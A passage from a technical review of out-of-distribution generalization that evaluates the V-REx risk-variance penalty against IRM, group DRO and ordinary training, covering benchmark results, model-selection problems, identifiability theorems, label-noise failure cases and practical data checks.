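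- Choose the network that is most accurate on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They include it to see how much a better choice could gain, and allow each method only 20 looks.

The table gives the accuracy averaged over all seven datasets.

| How the network is chosen | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
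|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Test environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any model-selection rule. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, against a published best of 84.5%. They suspect this was due to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which randomly cropped and recoloured the photographs and turned some of them grey. Ordinary training in DomainBed therefore already discourages the use of some style features that the penalties target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that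 a clear win was hard to get on these datasets, not that the other methods could never win.

### V-REx on the same datasets

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues added V-REx to the comparison, using the four datasets that need the least computation and choosing networks by validation on the training environments. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give figures for all seven datasets, but with the oracle rule. Each cell shows the accuracy of ordinary training and then of V-REx.

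| Dataset | Krueger and colleagues, validation on training environments | Do and colleagues, oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% → 52.1% | 57.8% → 67.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | not tested | 97.8% → 97.9% |
| VLCS | 77.4% → 77.9% | 77.6% → 78.1% |
| PACS | 85.7% → 85.8% | 86.7% → 87.2% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% → 66.7% | 66.4% → 65.7% |
| Terra Incognita | not tested | 53.0% → 51.4% |
| DomainNet | not tested | 41.3% → 30.1% |

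In the first comparison, the averages over the four datasets differ by less than 0.03 points. The standard errors on the photographs are around half a point, so the test could have missed an advantage of about a point, but not a large one.

Under oracle selection, V-REx clearly beats ordinary training on Colored MNIST but does much worse on DomainNet, where its standard error is 3.7 points. It averages 68.2% over all seven datasets, against 68.7% for ordinary training. Without DomainNet, it leads by 74.6% to 73.2%. Without Colored MNIST as well, the two are about level, at 76.1% and 76.3%. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, IRM and group DRO also scored 5.5 and 7.5 points below ordinary training on DomainNet under the first rule. One possible reason is that some DomainNet environments are harder than others, so equalising the losses means doing worse on the easy ones.

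Fishr, a closely related method that equalises the variance of the gradients, did better, averaging 70.8% in Do and colleagues' table, 2.1 points above ordinary training.

### Why Colored MNIST falls to 52%

V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST when researchers tuned it on the test environment, and 52.1% in DomainBed. Part of the difference is that the 68.7% is for the environment with reversed colours alone, while DomainBed averages over three choices of test environment.

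Suppose a model uses colour whenever colour is the best guide in the training data. If the reversed environment is the test, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the model scores about 10%. If the 80% environment is the test, the training environments have 90% and 10% agreement. Colour is then right half the time, so the model has to learn shape and should score about 73%, like the network that saw only greyscale digits. The same happens when the 90% environment is the test. The average of 10, 73 and 73 is 52, almost exactly DomainBed's result for ordinary training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for the methods it tested, with high accuracy in the two similar environments and poor accuracy in the reversed one.

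A model that always used shape would average about 73%. The V-REx model averaged 52.1%, which means it scored about 10% on the reversed colours, so the penalty had no visible effect.

The selection rule explains this. In the earlier experiment, the V-REx model that did well on reversed colours was 16 points less accurate than ordinary training on the training environments, so validation on those environments wrongly ranks it lower. A random search over β includes runs with a weak penalty, and validation selects one of those. IRM showed the same pattern in DomainBed, where its accuracy was 51.8% under validation and 70.2% under the oracle. Ordinary training rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%.

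Holding out a training environment to choose the settings does not solve the problem. When the reversed environment is the test, only two environments remain for training, and holding one out leaves one. The variance of a single risk is zero, so V-REx becomes ordinary training during this selection, and colour still predicts 80% or 90% of the labels in the held-out environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention a proposal to compare runs by their training objective, including the penalty. This cannot choose β for V-REx, because any given model's objective rises with β and the comparison therefore favours small values.

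Krueger and colleagues had also suggested tuning the method on a different dataset and carrying the settings over, as they did in their robot experiments. This works to the extent that the two datasets are alike.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a model selection rule is incomplete. A defender of V-REx can answer that the penalty is meant to give up some accuracy on familiar data, so a rule that maximises that accuracy will reject it whether or not it works. Both are right, so the tie on Colored MNIST is better evidence about selection than about the penalty.

 

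### Evaluations from 2026

The largest recent test that includes V-REx comes from outside computer vision. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained models to recognise activities such as walking, running and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. In one scenario the environments are six datasets, two of which come from the same people with the phone worn in different places. In the other they are four positions of the phone on the body. They crossed 13 training objectives with four networks, five ways of setting the initial weights and four variants of the architecture, for a total of 410,400 experiments. They chose models using only the training environments.

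Averaged over every setting in the search, V-REx was 7.0 points less accurate than ordinary training on a new dataset and 1.0 point less accurate for a new phone position. Only 33.6% of its runs beat ordinary training, the lowest share of the 12 alternatives. These averages include bad values of β, so they reflect the risk of tuning V-REx badly, not its best performance. Among the models that validation selected, no alternative objective was significantly better than ordinary training in either scenario.

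In one ranking, V-REx combined with a form of pretraining and a layer that adapts its filters to each input tied with two other combinations for second place. This combination reached 51.8% accuracy on new phone positions, 4.2 points above plain ordinary training. An improved version of ordinary training with the same two additions came first with 52.5%. Nine of the ten best combinations include the adaptive layer, so V-REx probably contributed little to the gain. Picking the best of 260 combinations by test accuracy also favours lucky ones.

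The study also measured how much is lost by choosing models without test data. It looked at combinations that changed the objective, the initial weights and the architecture together. On new datasets, choosing by validation performance achieved 53% of the gain from choosing by test performance. On new positions, it achieved 26%.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods for data that combine sources such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks, with the same search budget for each method and validation on the training environments. They describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal. That fits the best method's gain of 1.0 point in judging sentiment better than the best gains of 5.1 points in recognising kitchen activities from video and sound and 8.3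 points in diagnosing motor faults. The method that did best on the kitchen task came last on motor faults, behind ordinary training. The study did not test V-REx, and its methods mostly change how a network combines its sources, so the results provide little evidence about equalising losses.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer DomainBed table, again with validation on the training environments. Over PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, ordinary training averages 59.8% and Fishr 60.8%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a small transformer, a more recent type of network, raises ordinary training to 61.9%, about twice the gain from Fishr. In the same paper, forcing a network's internal features to match across all the environments of PACS lowered its accuracy from 89.1% to 87.1%. Matching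 features is a stronger demand than matching average losses, so V-REx would not necessarily lower accuracy as much.

### Large pretrained features

Better features have improved these scores far more than any penalty has. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained only a linear classifier, in the ordinary way, on fixed features from CLIP. The large version of CLIP reached 98.6% on PACS, equal to the best published result, and the small version reached 95.0%. With a ResNet-50, V-REx had raised accuracy on the same dataset from 85.7% to 85.8%. Zhu and colleagues do not include V-REx in their main comparisons, but it could add at most 1.4 points to the large model's accuracy.

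They also give a formal reason why ordinary training is hard to beat on such data. If a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment, it is also the best one for the pooled data, and ordinary training will find it given a flexible enough model and enough data. Knowing which environment an example came from does not improve the prediction. PACS plausibly meets this condition, since a dog is labelled a dog whether it is drawn or photographed. Colored MNIST does not, because the best classifier links a colour to one label in one environment and to the opposite label in another.

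No penalty can make up for information missing from the input. In one experiment, 1,481 annotators rated the sentiment of sentences and often disagreed about the same sentence. Ordinary training and group DRO both scored 49.1%, and IRM scored 48.1%. A model that also received a description of the annotator scored 90.5%. V-REx predicts from the input alone, so it would presumably have scored about the same as the first three.

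High scores from pretrained features may partly reflect what the pretraining data contained. A network pretrained on cartoons and sketches has, in effect, already seen a held-out environment of such images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises this problem of leaked test information and notes that the usual definition of the task does not cover pretrained weights. The 2024 version recommends starting from self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, or from random weights, and testing on several environments.

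Pretrained features also help much less with correlation shift. In Bai and colleagues' experiments on image pairs, ordinary training on fixed CLIP features scored far below chance on the reversed colours and barely above it on the worst group of Waterbirds. The features represented the colour and the background well, in addition to the digit and the bird, and ordinary training used whichever predicted the labels best. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

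### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Defenders of the penalties reply that most benchmarks contain little of the shift the penalties address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves write that in six of their seven datasets, all but Colored MNIST, the environment probably changes only the pictures, not the relation between picture and label.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this into a measurement. They consider features that do not determine the label, such as colour or drawing style, and compare their distribution p in the training data with their distribution q in the test data. Some values of these features occur in only one of the two, and the amount of such novelty is the diversity shift:

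D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values z found in only one of the two.

Other values occur in both but go with different labels, which is correlation shift:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values z found in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, red and green each make up about half of the pictures in both the training and test data, so the diversity shift is zero. A colour goes with its usual label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test data. The difference is 0.75 for each label, which gives a correlation shift of 0.75. If a model is trained on photographs and tested on sketches, and no style occurs in both, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

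Real images do not come with a list of such features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell from a picture and its label whether an example comes from the training or test set, then apply the formulas to the features it learns. They found that most datasets have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, a set of medical images, have mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified set of celebrity photographs have mainly correlation shift. Correlation shift is not confined to artificial tasks, since it also appeared between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later collection that looks almost the same to people.

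On the four datasets with diversity shift, V-REx did about as well as ordinary training or slightly worse: 81.8% against 81.5% on PACS, 63.5% against 63.3% on OfficeHome, 40.7% against 42.6% on Terra Incognita and 94.1% against 94.7% on Camelyon17. Only three of the 15 alternatives ranked above ordinary training overall on these datasets, and none of the three was a variance penalty. Most methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of data.

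This supports the reply only in part, because Ye and colleagues chose the networks for Colored MNIST and the celebrity photographs with validation data from the test environment. Their comparison leaves open whether anyone could find the right settings without such data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the split and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

### When familiar and unfamiliar accuracy rise together

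Another way to check a benchmark is to train many models and compare their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. On many popular benchmarks the two accuracies rise together, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks do not test what they are meant to test. If a spurious feature helped on familiar data and hurt on unfamiliar data, relying on it more would raise one accuracy and lower the other. In their view, ordinary training wins because the benchmarks lack such harmful shifts.

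Colored MNIST is a suitable benchmark because relying on colour raises accuracy on the training environments and lowers it when the colours are reversed. A model that follows colour on a share p of the pictures, and shape on the rest, has an accuracy of 75 + 10p percent on the training environments and 75 − 65p percent on the reversed one. Each point of training-environment accuracy gained through colour therefore lowers accuracy on the reversed colours by 6.5 points. On a benchmark where the two accuracies rise together, whatever makes ordinary training accurate on familiar data also helps under shift, so a penalty that gives up familiar accuracy should do worse.

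The pattern is not a perfect test in either direction. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a rising line can come from mixing different kinds of test example. They searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of the test data where the pattern breaks down, and found subsets whose examples share something recognisable. Any such search will find some exceptions by chance, so the case depends on how coherent the subsets are. If the subsets are real, the old benchmarks do contain harmful correlation shift that the average accuracy conceals.

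*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data move in opposite directions. This pattern therefore doesn't prove that the data contain a spurious feature. Colored MNIST has both noisy labels and a spurious feature.

### The comparison that would settle it

A decisive benchmark would need real data with a large correlation shift, and training environments that show the shift without making the problem easy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* tested two extensions of Colored MNIST that illustrate the difficulty. Each added a third training environment to the two in which colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time. With 70% agreement in the third environment, accuracy in the worst environment remained far below accuracy in the typical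 one. Colour then agreed with the label in 80% of all training pictures, compared with 75% for shape, so no rule based on accuracy in the training environments would choose a model that gives up colour. With 20% agreement in the third environment, the gap nearly closed. Colour then agreed with the label in only 63% of training pictures, so ordinary training learns shape and needs no penalty.

To test the penalties fairly, researchers would tune V-REx on some datasets with measured correlation shift, publish the rule for setting β (the penalty strength), and then apply the rule once to datasets that nobody had used for tuning. The multiplier on the standard deviation in RVP might transfer to new datasets more easily than β, because it does not depend on the scale of the loss. Ordinary training and group DRO would get the same pretrained features and the same number of trials. The score would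 be accuracy in the worst held-out environment, over enough runs to detect a difference of two or three points.

If V-REx won by more than that on several such datasets, the ties on DomainBed would be due to the choice of datasets and selection rule. If ordinary training tied again, with a large correlation shift and a fair rule for β, the sceptics' conclusion would also hold in the one setting where theory predicts an advantage for the penalty. None of the studies above includes this comparison.

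## Does equal loss identify the stable relationship?

V-REx favours models whose risk is the same in every training environment. Its users want a model that relies only on relations to the label that also hold in other environments. Favouring equal risk leads to such a model if models of this kind have equal risks and no better model also has equal risks. Whether these conditions hold depends on what differs between the training environments.

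### Two recovery theorems

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to identify the stable relationship under three assumptions. The inputs must include every direct cause of the label. The environments may differ only through interventions on the inputs, which change how the inputs arise but not how the label arises from its causes. Finally, the label must be equally hard to predict at every input.

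The first theorem assumes squared error and a linear system, in which every variable is a weighted sum of others plus normally distributed noise. It also assumes that, for each input, there are three environments that set that input to three different constants. Under these assumptions, a linear model with equal risks in all the environments has exactly the causal coefficients, which are zero for any input that is not a direct cause of the label.

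The proof rests on the fact that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. Let γ_i be the true coefficient of input X_i, b_i the model's coefficient and ε the noise in the label. The model's error is then

Σ_i (γ_i − b_i)X_i + ε.

Suppose some coefficients are wrong. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, take one, X_j, that has no effect on any of the others. When someone sets X_j to x, the error becomes (γ_j − b_j)x + S, where S collects the remaining terms and has the same distribution whatever x is. The risk is

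(γ_j − b_j)²x² + 2(γ_j − b_j)E[S]x + E[S²].

This is a quadratic in x, so it cannot have the same value at three different x. The coefficient of X_j must therefore be correct.

Equal risk at two values of X may not be enough to identify the stable relationship. Suppose Y is X plus noise of variance 1. When X is set to x, the model bX has a risk of (1 − b)²x² + 1, so its risks at x = 1 and x = −1 are equal for every b. In a third environment with x = 2, the risk is 4(1 − b)² + 1, and all three risks are equal only when b = 1.

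Ten inputs would need thirty such environments. A laboratory might be able to create them, but different hospitals or cameras rarely hold one variable constant and leave the rest alone. The theorem has an advantage over invariant causal prediction because it requires only the average squared error to match, not the whole distribution of errors.

The second theorem drops linearity and covers any loss that only the true probabilities minimise, such as the logistic loss. In return it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, of which there are infinitely many. The true mechanism, which gives the probability of each label from its causes, has the same loss at every input because of the equal-difficulty assumption, and therefore the same risk in every environment. Any other model differs from it at some input x and does worse in the environment that fixes the inputs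 at x. If that model's risks are all equal, they all have this higher value, so the mechanism has the lowest risk of all the models with equal risks. (Equality alone would not suffice here, since a classifier that always answers 50% has equal risks too.)

Krueger and colleagues present the second theorem only as insight into why the principle relates to causes. They add that ordinary training has no such guarantee even with all these environments, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each. If nearly all the data came from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, ordinary training would still learn to rely on colour.

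### One cause and one effect

The smallest interesting case has one cause and one effect of the label:

- X₁ = N₁
- Y = X₁ + N_Y
- X₂ = Y + N₂

The three N are independent noise terms with variances σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂². The model predicts Y with αX₁ + βX₂. (Here β is a coefficient, not the weight of the V-REx penalty.) Substituting the equations gives an error of (α + β − 1)N₁ + (β − 1)N_Y + βN₂, so the risk is

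(α + β − 1)²σ₁² + (β − 1)²σ_Y² + β²σ₂².

Suppose one of the three variances is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while the other two stay at 1. The risks are equal only if the term with the changing variance is zero. The table shows the lowest-risk model that meets this condition and the model that ordinary training finds. V-REx approaches the first model as its penalty grows.

| Noise that differs | Equal risks require | V-REx (α, β) | Ordinary training (α, β) |
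|---|---|---|---|
| in X₂ | β = 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| in Y | β = 1 | 0, 1 | 0.29, 0.71 |
| in X₁ | α + β = 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

V-REx recovers the causal predictor, as intended, if only the noise in X₂ differs between environments, but if only the noise in Y differs, it predicts the label entirely from its effect, X₂. The causal predictor then has risks of 1 and 4, because N_Y cannot be predicted from X₁, while X₂ alone has a risk of 1 in both environments. Ordinary training already favours X₂, and the penalty increases the model's reliance on it. If the variance of the noise in X₂ later rises to 100 and the other two variances are 1, the causal predictor has a risk of 1, the ordinary model about 51, and the V-REx model 100.

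If only the spread of X₁ differs, the ordinary model already has a risk of 0.5 in both environments and the penalty is zero. The model uses X₂, but no method could learn from these environments that the link between Y and X₂ could change.

It may also be that no model has equal risks. If the noise in both Y and X₂ rises from 1 to 4, the gap between the risks is 3(β − 1)² + 3β², which is never zero. The gap is smallest at β = 0.5, so a strong penalty leads to a model that gives half its weight to the effect.

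### Label noise that differs between environments

The situation in the second row of the table is common, because annotators at one source may be more careful than those at another. Krueger and colleagues simulated it with versions of the chain that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. They ran each experiment seven times and measured the average squared error of the estimated coefficients.

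When the noise in the effects differed between environments, V-REx and IRM both had errors of 0.001 on the coefficients of the causes. On the coefficients of the effects, the error was 0.008 for V-REx and 0.001 for IRM. The two also did about equally well when hidden variables influenced both the inputs and the label. When the label noise differed between environments, the error on the coefficients of the effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM.

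IRM handles unequal label noise better because it only requires the expected label, given the features, to be the same in each environment. Here the expected value of Y given X₁ is X₁, however noisy Y is. The guarantees for the quantile risk method and the negative-weight method assume equal label noise, so both methods share V-REx's weakness.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of Y from the risk in each environment. The error on the effects fell from 19.2 to 1.0 in the experiment where label noise varied, but rose from 0.008 to 1.4 in the one where it was constant. The example above suggests why. The variance of Y is σ₁² + σ_Y², and the causal predictor has a risk of σ_Y², so its adjusted risk is −σ₁², which varies whenever the spread of X₁ does. Subtracting σ_Y² alone would give the right answer in the second row of the table, but that requires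 knowing σ_Y².

Label noise that differs between environments can also make V-REx fail on coloured digits. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and the labels are wrong 25% of the time in the first and 35% in the second. Shape then has error rates of 0.25 and 0.35, and colour has 0.20 and 0.10. A rule that follows colour on a random half of the pictures and shape on the rest has an error rate of 0.225 in both environments, so its penalty is zero and it beats shape on average. However large the penalty weight, V-REx would not reduce colour's share below half. If the colours were reversed so that colour agreed with the label 10% of the time, and label noise were 25%, the rule would be wrong 57.5% of the time.

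Krueger and colleagues argue that it is not overly restrictive to assume that nothing intervenes on the label. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, drop that assumption and let the probability of each label given its causes change between environments. Their method needs unlabelled inputs from the new environment and an effect of the label whose own mechanism stays the same. Suppose that, for patients of a given age, a blood marker averages 20 in those with a disease and 10 in those without, at every hospital. If the marker averages 13 among patients of that age at a new hospital, then 30% of them have the disease. The method learns the first two averages from the labelled training data and estimates the new hospital's average from the unlabelled data. A method that kept only the label's causes would discard the marker, because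 it is an effect of the disease.

### Equal losses and equal functions

V-REx compares risks, while IRM and related methods check whether the same function is the best predictor in every environment. In the case with uneven label noise, comparing functions shows that X₂ is the wrong answer. The predictor X₂ has a risk of 1 in both environments, but the best weight on X₂ alone is 0.67 in the first and 0.83 in the second. For X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both.

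Comparing functions across environments can also miss an unstable feature. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, give an example where Y is X₀ plus noise, each with variance 1, and X₁ is an effect of Y. In the first environment, X₁ is Y plus noise of variance 2. In the second, it is Y/2 plus noise of variance 1.5. When X₁ alone is used to predict Y, its best weight is 0.5 in both environments, because the weaker link and the smaller noise cancel. The risks are 1 and 1.5, so comparing risks does expose the unstable feature here.

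Zhang and colleagues therefore require both the least-squares coefficients and the risks to be equal. In simulations of this example, with eight irrelevant variables added and 500 observations per environment, a method that compares only coefficients often selected the effect as well as the cause. The stricter rule still requires constant label noise. If the noise in Y varies as in the second row of the table, no set of variables passes, not even X₁ alone, though selecting nothing is less misleading than selecting X₂.

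Their paper also shows how a model fitted to pooled data can hide a change. Let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and let X₂ be a noisy copy of X₁. X₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, and the copying noise has variance 4 and then 1. The best weight on X₂ alone is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The pooled regression gives it 0.5, and its errors have variance 2.25 in both environments. If X₁ were missing from the data, the V-REx penalty would therefore be zero for this model. Invariant causal prediction also compares the errors of a pooled regression, so it would accept both {X₁} and {X₂}. It returns only the variables shared by every accepted set, so it would return no causes.

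IRM's practical version tests only the effect of scaling the model's output, which is a much weaker test than comparing the average label at every value of the representation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the difference matters even in its two-bit version of Colored MNIST. There, any representation that passes the stronger test in two training environments also passes it in every other environment of the same family, so IRM's failures on this task do not come from having too few environments.

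### When the stable features shift

Equal label noise does not guarantee equal risk across clinics if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the best possible diagnosis is wrong for 10% of non-smokers and 40% of smokers at every clinic. A clinic where 20% of patients smoke then has a risk of 0.16, and one where half of them smoke has a risk of 0.25. V-REx penalises this difference even though the model doesn't rely on anything unstable.

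Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, correct for this by weighting the losses before comparing them. Each patient's loss at one clinic is multiplied by how common that type of patient is at the other. The weighted risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08 at the first clinic, and the same products in a different order give 0.08 at the second. A model that uses only stable features always passes this test. For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove a converse: a model that passes must give no weight to spurious features, provided that there are more environments than spurious features and the weights are not degenerate. (Weights of zero would let every model pass.)

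The weights depend on how common each value of the stable features is, which we don't know until we find those features. The method alternates between estimating these frequencies from the current model's features and retraining the model with the new weights. Wong and colleagues give no guarantee that this converges. If one clinic treated only smokers and the other treated no smokers, the weights would all be zero and the comparison would give no information.

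Wong and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits with label noise that depended on the digit. The environments had the same mix of digits in one version and different mixes in the other. The table gives accuracy on the test environment, with settings chosen on data from that environment.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.8% | 51.1% |
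| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

They also computed the V-REx penalty for two ideal predictors, one using only the digit and the other only colour. When every domain had the same mix of digits, the digit predictor's penalty was zero. When the mixes differed, it was 0.0011, against 0.0004 for the colour predictor, so the penalty favoured colour. On five DomainBed datasets, where all methods started from the same pretrained features, the weighted method averaged 62.5%, ordinary training 62.0% and V-REx 61.0%. Either these datasets contain little of the problem that the weights correct, or the estimated weights are too poor to help.

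### How many environments

Two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that more spurious features require more environments. In their model, the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the means of the spurious features given the label differ between environments. When the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

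With fewer environments, changes in the spurious features can cancel out. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the spurious features are brightness and sharpness, each with noise of variance 1. In the first environment, brightness averages 1 times the label and sharpness 0.5 times the label. In the second, these numbers are swapped. The sum of the two features averages 1.5 times the label in both environments and has the same noise. A classifier based on the sum has the same risk in both, with an error rate of about 14%, so IRM and V-REx both accept it. If both features' correlations with the label reversed, it would be wrong about 86% of the time. In a third environment where both features average 1 times the label, the sum would average 2 times the label, and the classifier's risk would no longer be equal across environments.

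A photograph may have hundreds of spurious dimensions, and DomainBed's datasets typically have three to five training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their linear theorem pessimistic, because the number of environments it requires grows with the number of parameters in the representation. They also noted that two environments often sufficed in their experiments, and suggested that in such problems only the causal representation can match across both.

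Two environments can be enough for the negative-weight method when the second adds noise to every input, because extra noise in every direction produces no opposing changes that could cancel out. Brightness and sharpness could cancel because one link became stronger while the other became weaker.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show a further problem with deep networks. They construct a nonlinear predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and behaves like the ordinary model everywhere else. With 100 spurious dimensions, their formula allows a version that differs from the stable predictor on about 4 training examples in a million, so IRM barely penalizes it. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the ordinary model on almost every example, and if the spurious links reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. They extend their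 results to V-REx and similar objectives, and conclude that these do not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in the nonlinear case.

The construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find one. Gradient descent would be unlikely to produce a network that switches strategy just outside the training data, and networks trained with V-REx on coloured digits still used shape when the colours were reversed. But that success depends on how networks extrapolate, which the penalty does not control.

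### Limits on finding the stable features

Even when the data determine the stable features, finding them can take too much computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, with just two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists. The problem stays hard even when the correct answer is unique. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, including gradient descent on a variance penalty, can solve every case.

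This kind of hardness concerns the worst cases. The efficient solution with negative weights avoids it by assuming that the environments differ through added random disturbances. Zhang and colleagues solve their selection problem exactly with a method that discards whole families of variable sets at once, but its running time grows quickly with the number of variables. In their simulations, a much faster method that adds or removes one variable at a time gave essentially the same estimates, so those problems were not hard.

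Under a hardness assumption about a related problem, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct cases where an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm succeeds with the same amount. In their experiments with 20 features, 4 of them stable, the exhaustive search needed up to 27 times less data than the best fast method. Trying all 4,845 sets of four features is feasible, but an exhaustive search over thousands of features is not.

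For linear models with normally distributed data, they also find a threshold for the number of examples per environment, below which no method can reliably recover the stable features:

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

Here d is the number of dimensions, k the number of stable ones, |E| the number of environments and γ the largest difference between environments in the spurious features. Doubling γ cuts the examples needed per environment to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments only halves them, so the total stays the same. The formula assumes that every spurious direction varies across the environments, which again requires more environments than spurious dimensions. In the experiments with 20 features, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features found from 20%, no better than picking at random, to 100%. Using ten times as much data raised the share from 70% to 100%.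 Data from two very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than data from several similar ones.

### What to check in the data

Label noise is the first thing to check before using V-REx. Several people could relabel a few hundred examples from each environment. If they disagree on 5% of cases in one and 15% in another, a good model should have unequal risks, and a strong penalty is likely to push it towards spurious features. Differences in difficulty cause the same problem. If the risks differ overall but match among smokers and among non-smokers, the difference comes from the mix of patients.

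Refitting the last layer of the trained network separately in each environment also helps. If the risks are equal but the refitted weights differ by more than sampling error, two changes have probably cancelled out, as they did with the weights of 0.67 and 0.83 on X₂.

Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and looking at the range. On Colored MNIST, colour has a correlation of 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, while shape has 0.5 in both. They also measured the range for the features that an ordinarily trained network had learned on two versions of Colored MNIST. The median range was 0.12 when the environments barely differed and 0.45 when they were very different, and IRM's accuracy on the worst group was 61% and 84% respectively. If the range is small for every feature, they recommend collecting data from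 more diverse environments rather than more data from similar ones.

The range can mislead because a correlation also depends on how spread out a feature is. In the chain above, raising the variance of X₁ from 1 to 4 raises its correlation with Y from 0.71 to 0.89, although its effect on Y has not changed. Regression coefficients do not depend on a feature's spread in this way.

For small tables of variables, Zhang and colleagues offer a formal test. For each variable, the test searches for the set of predictors that has the most stable relationship to the label and leaves that variable out. If even this relationship changes significantly between environments, the variable is probably a direct cause of the label. The test limits false discoveries even when there are too few environments to identify all the causes.

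All of these checks can accept a feature that is caused by the label if its link to the label is equally strong in every training environment. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of downstream measurements in biology, which can look stable without being part of the mechanism that produces the outcome. Such a feature is useful for prediction as long as its link to the label holds. Only knowledge of how the data arose can show whether it will hold, such as knowing whether a hospital measures a blood marker before or after treatment begins.

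## Does the penalty still act once a network fits its training data?

A large neural network can often fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. The loss in every environment is then close to zero, and so is its variance between environments, whichever features the network relies on. A penalty that compares training losses therefore provides almost no signal about which features to use. Researchers rarely try to prevent such fitting because it often does no harm on new data of the same kind.

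The V-REx penalty shrinks with the square of the risks. If the highest training risk is r, the variance is at most r²/4. With β = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the penalty can be as large as 0.25, which is 25 times r. With r = 0.000001, it is at most 0.25% of r. The gradient weights also become nearly equal. With the same β, risks of 0 and 0.000001 give weights of 0.99 and 1.01, so training is almost the same as without the penalty. A larger β keeps the penalty active at lower risks, but the network can also lower a large penalty by memorising its examples faster.

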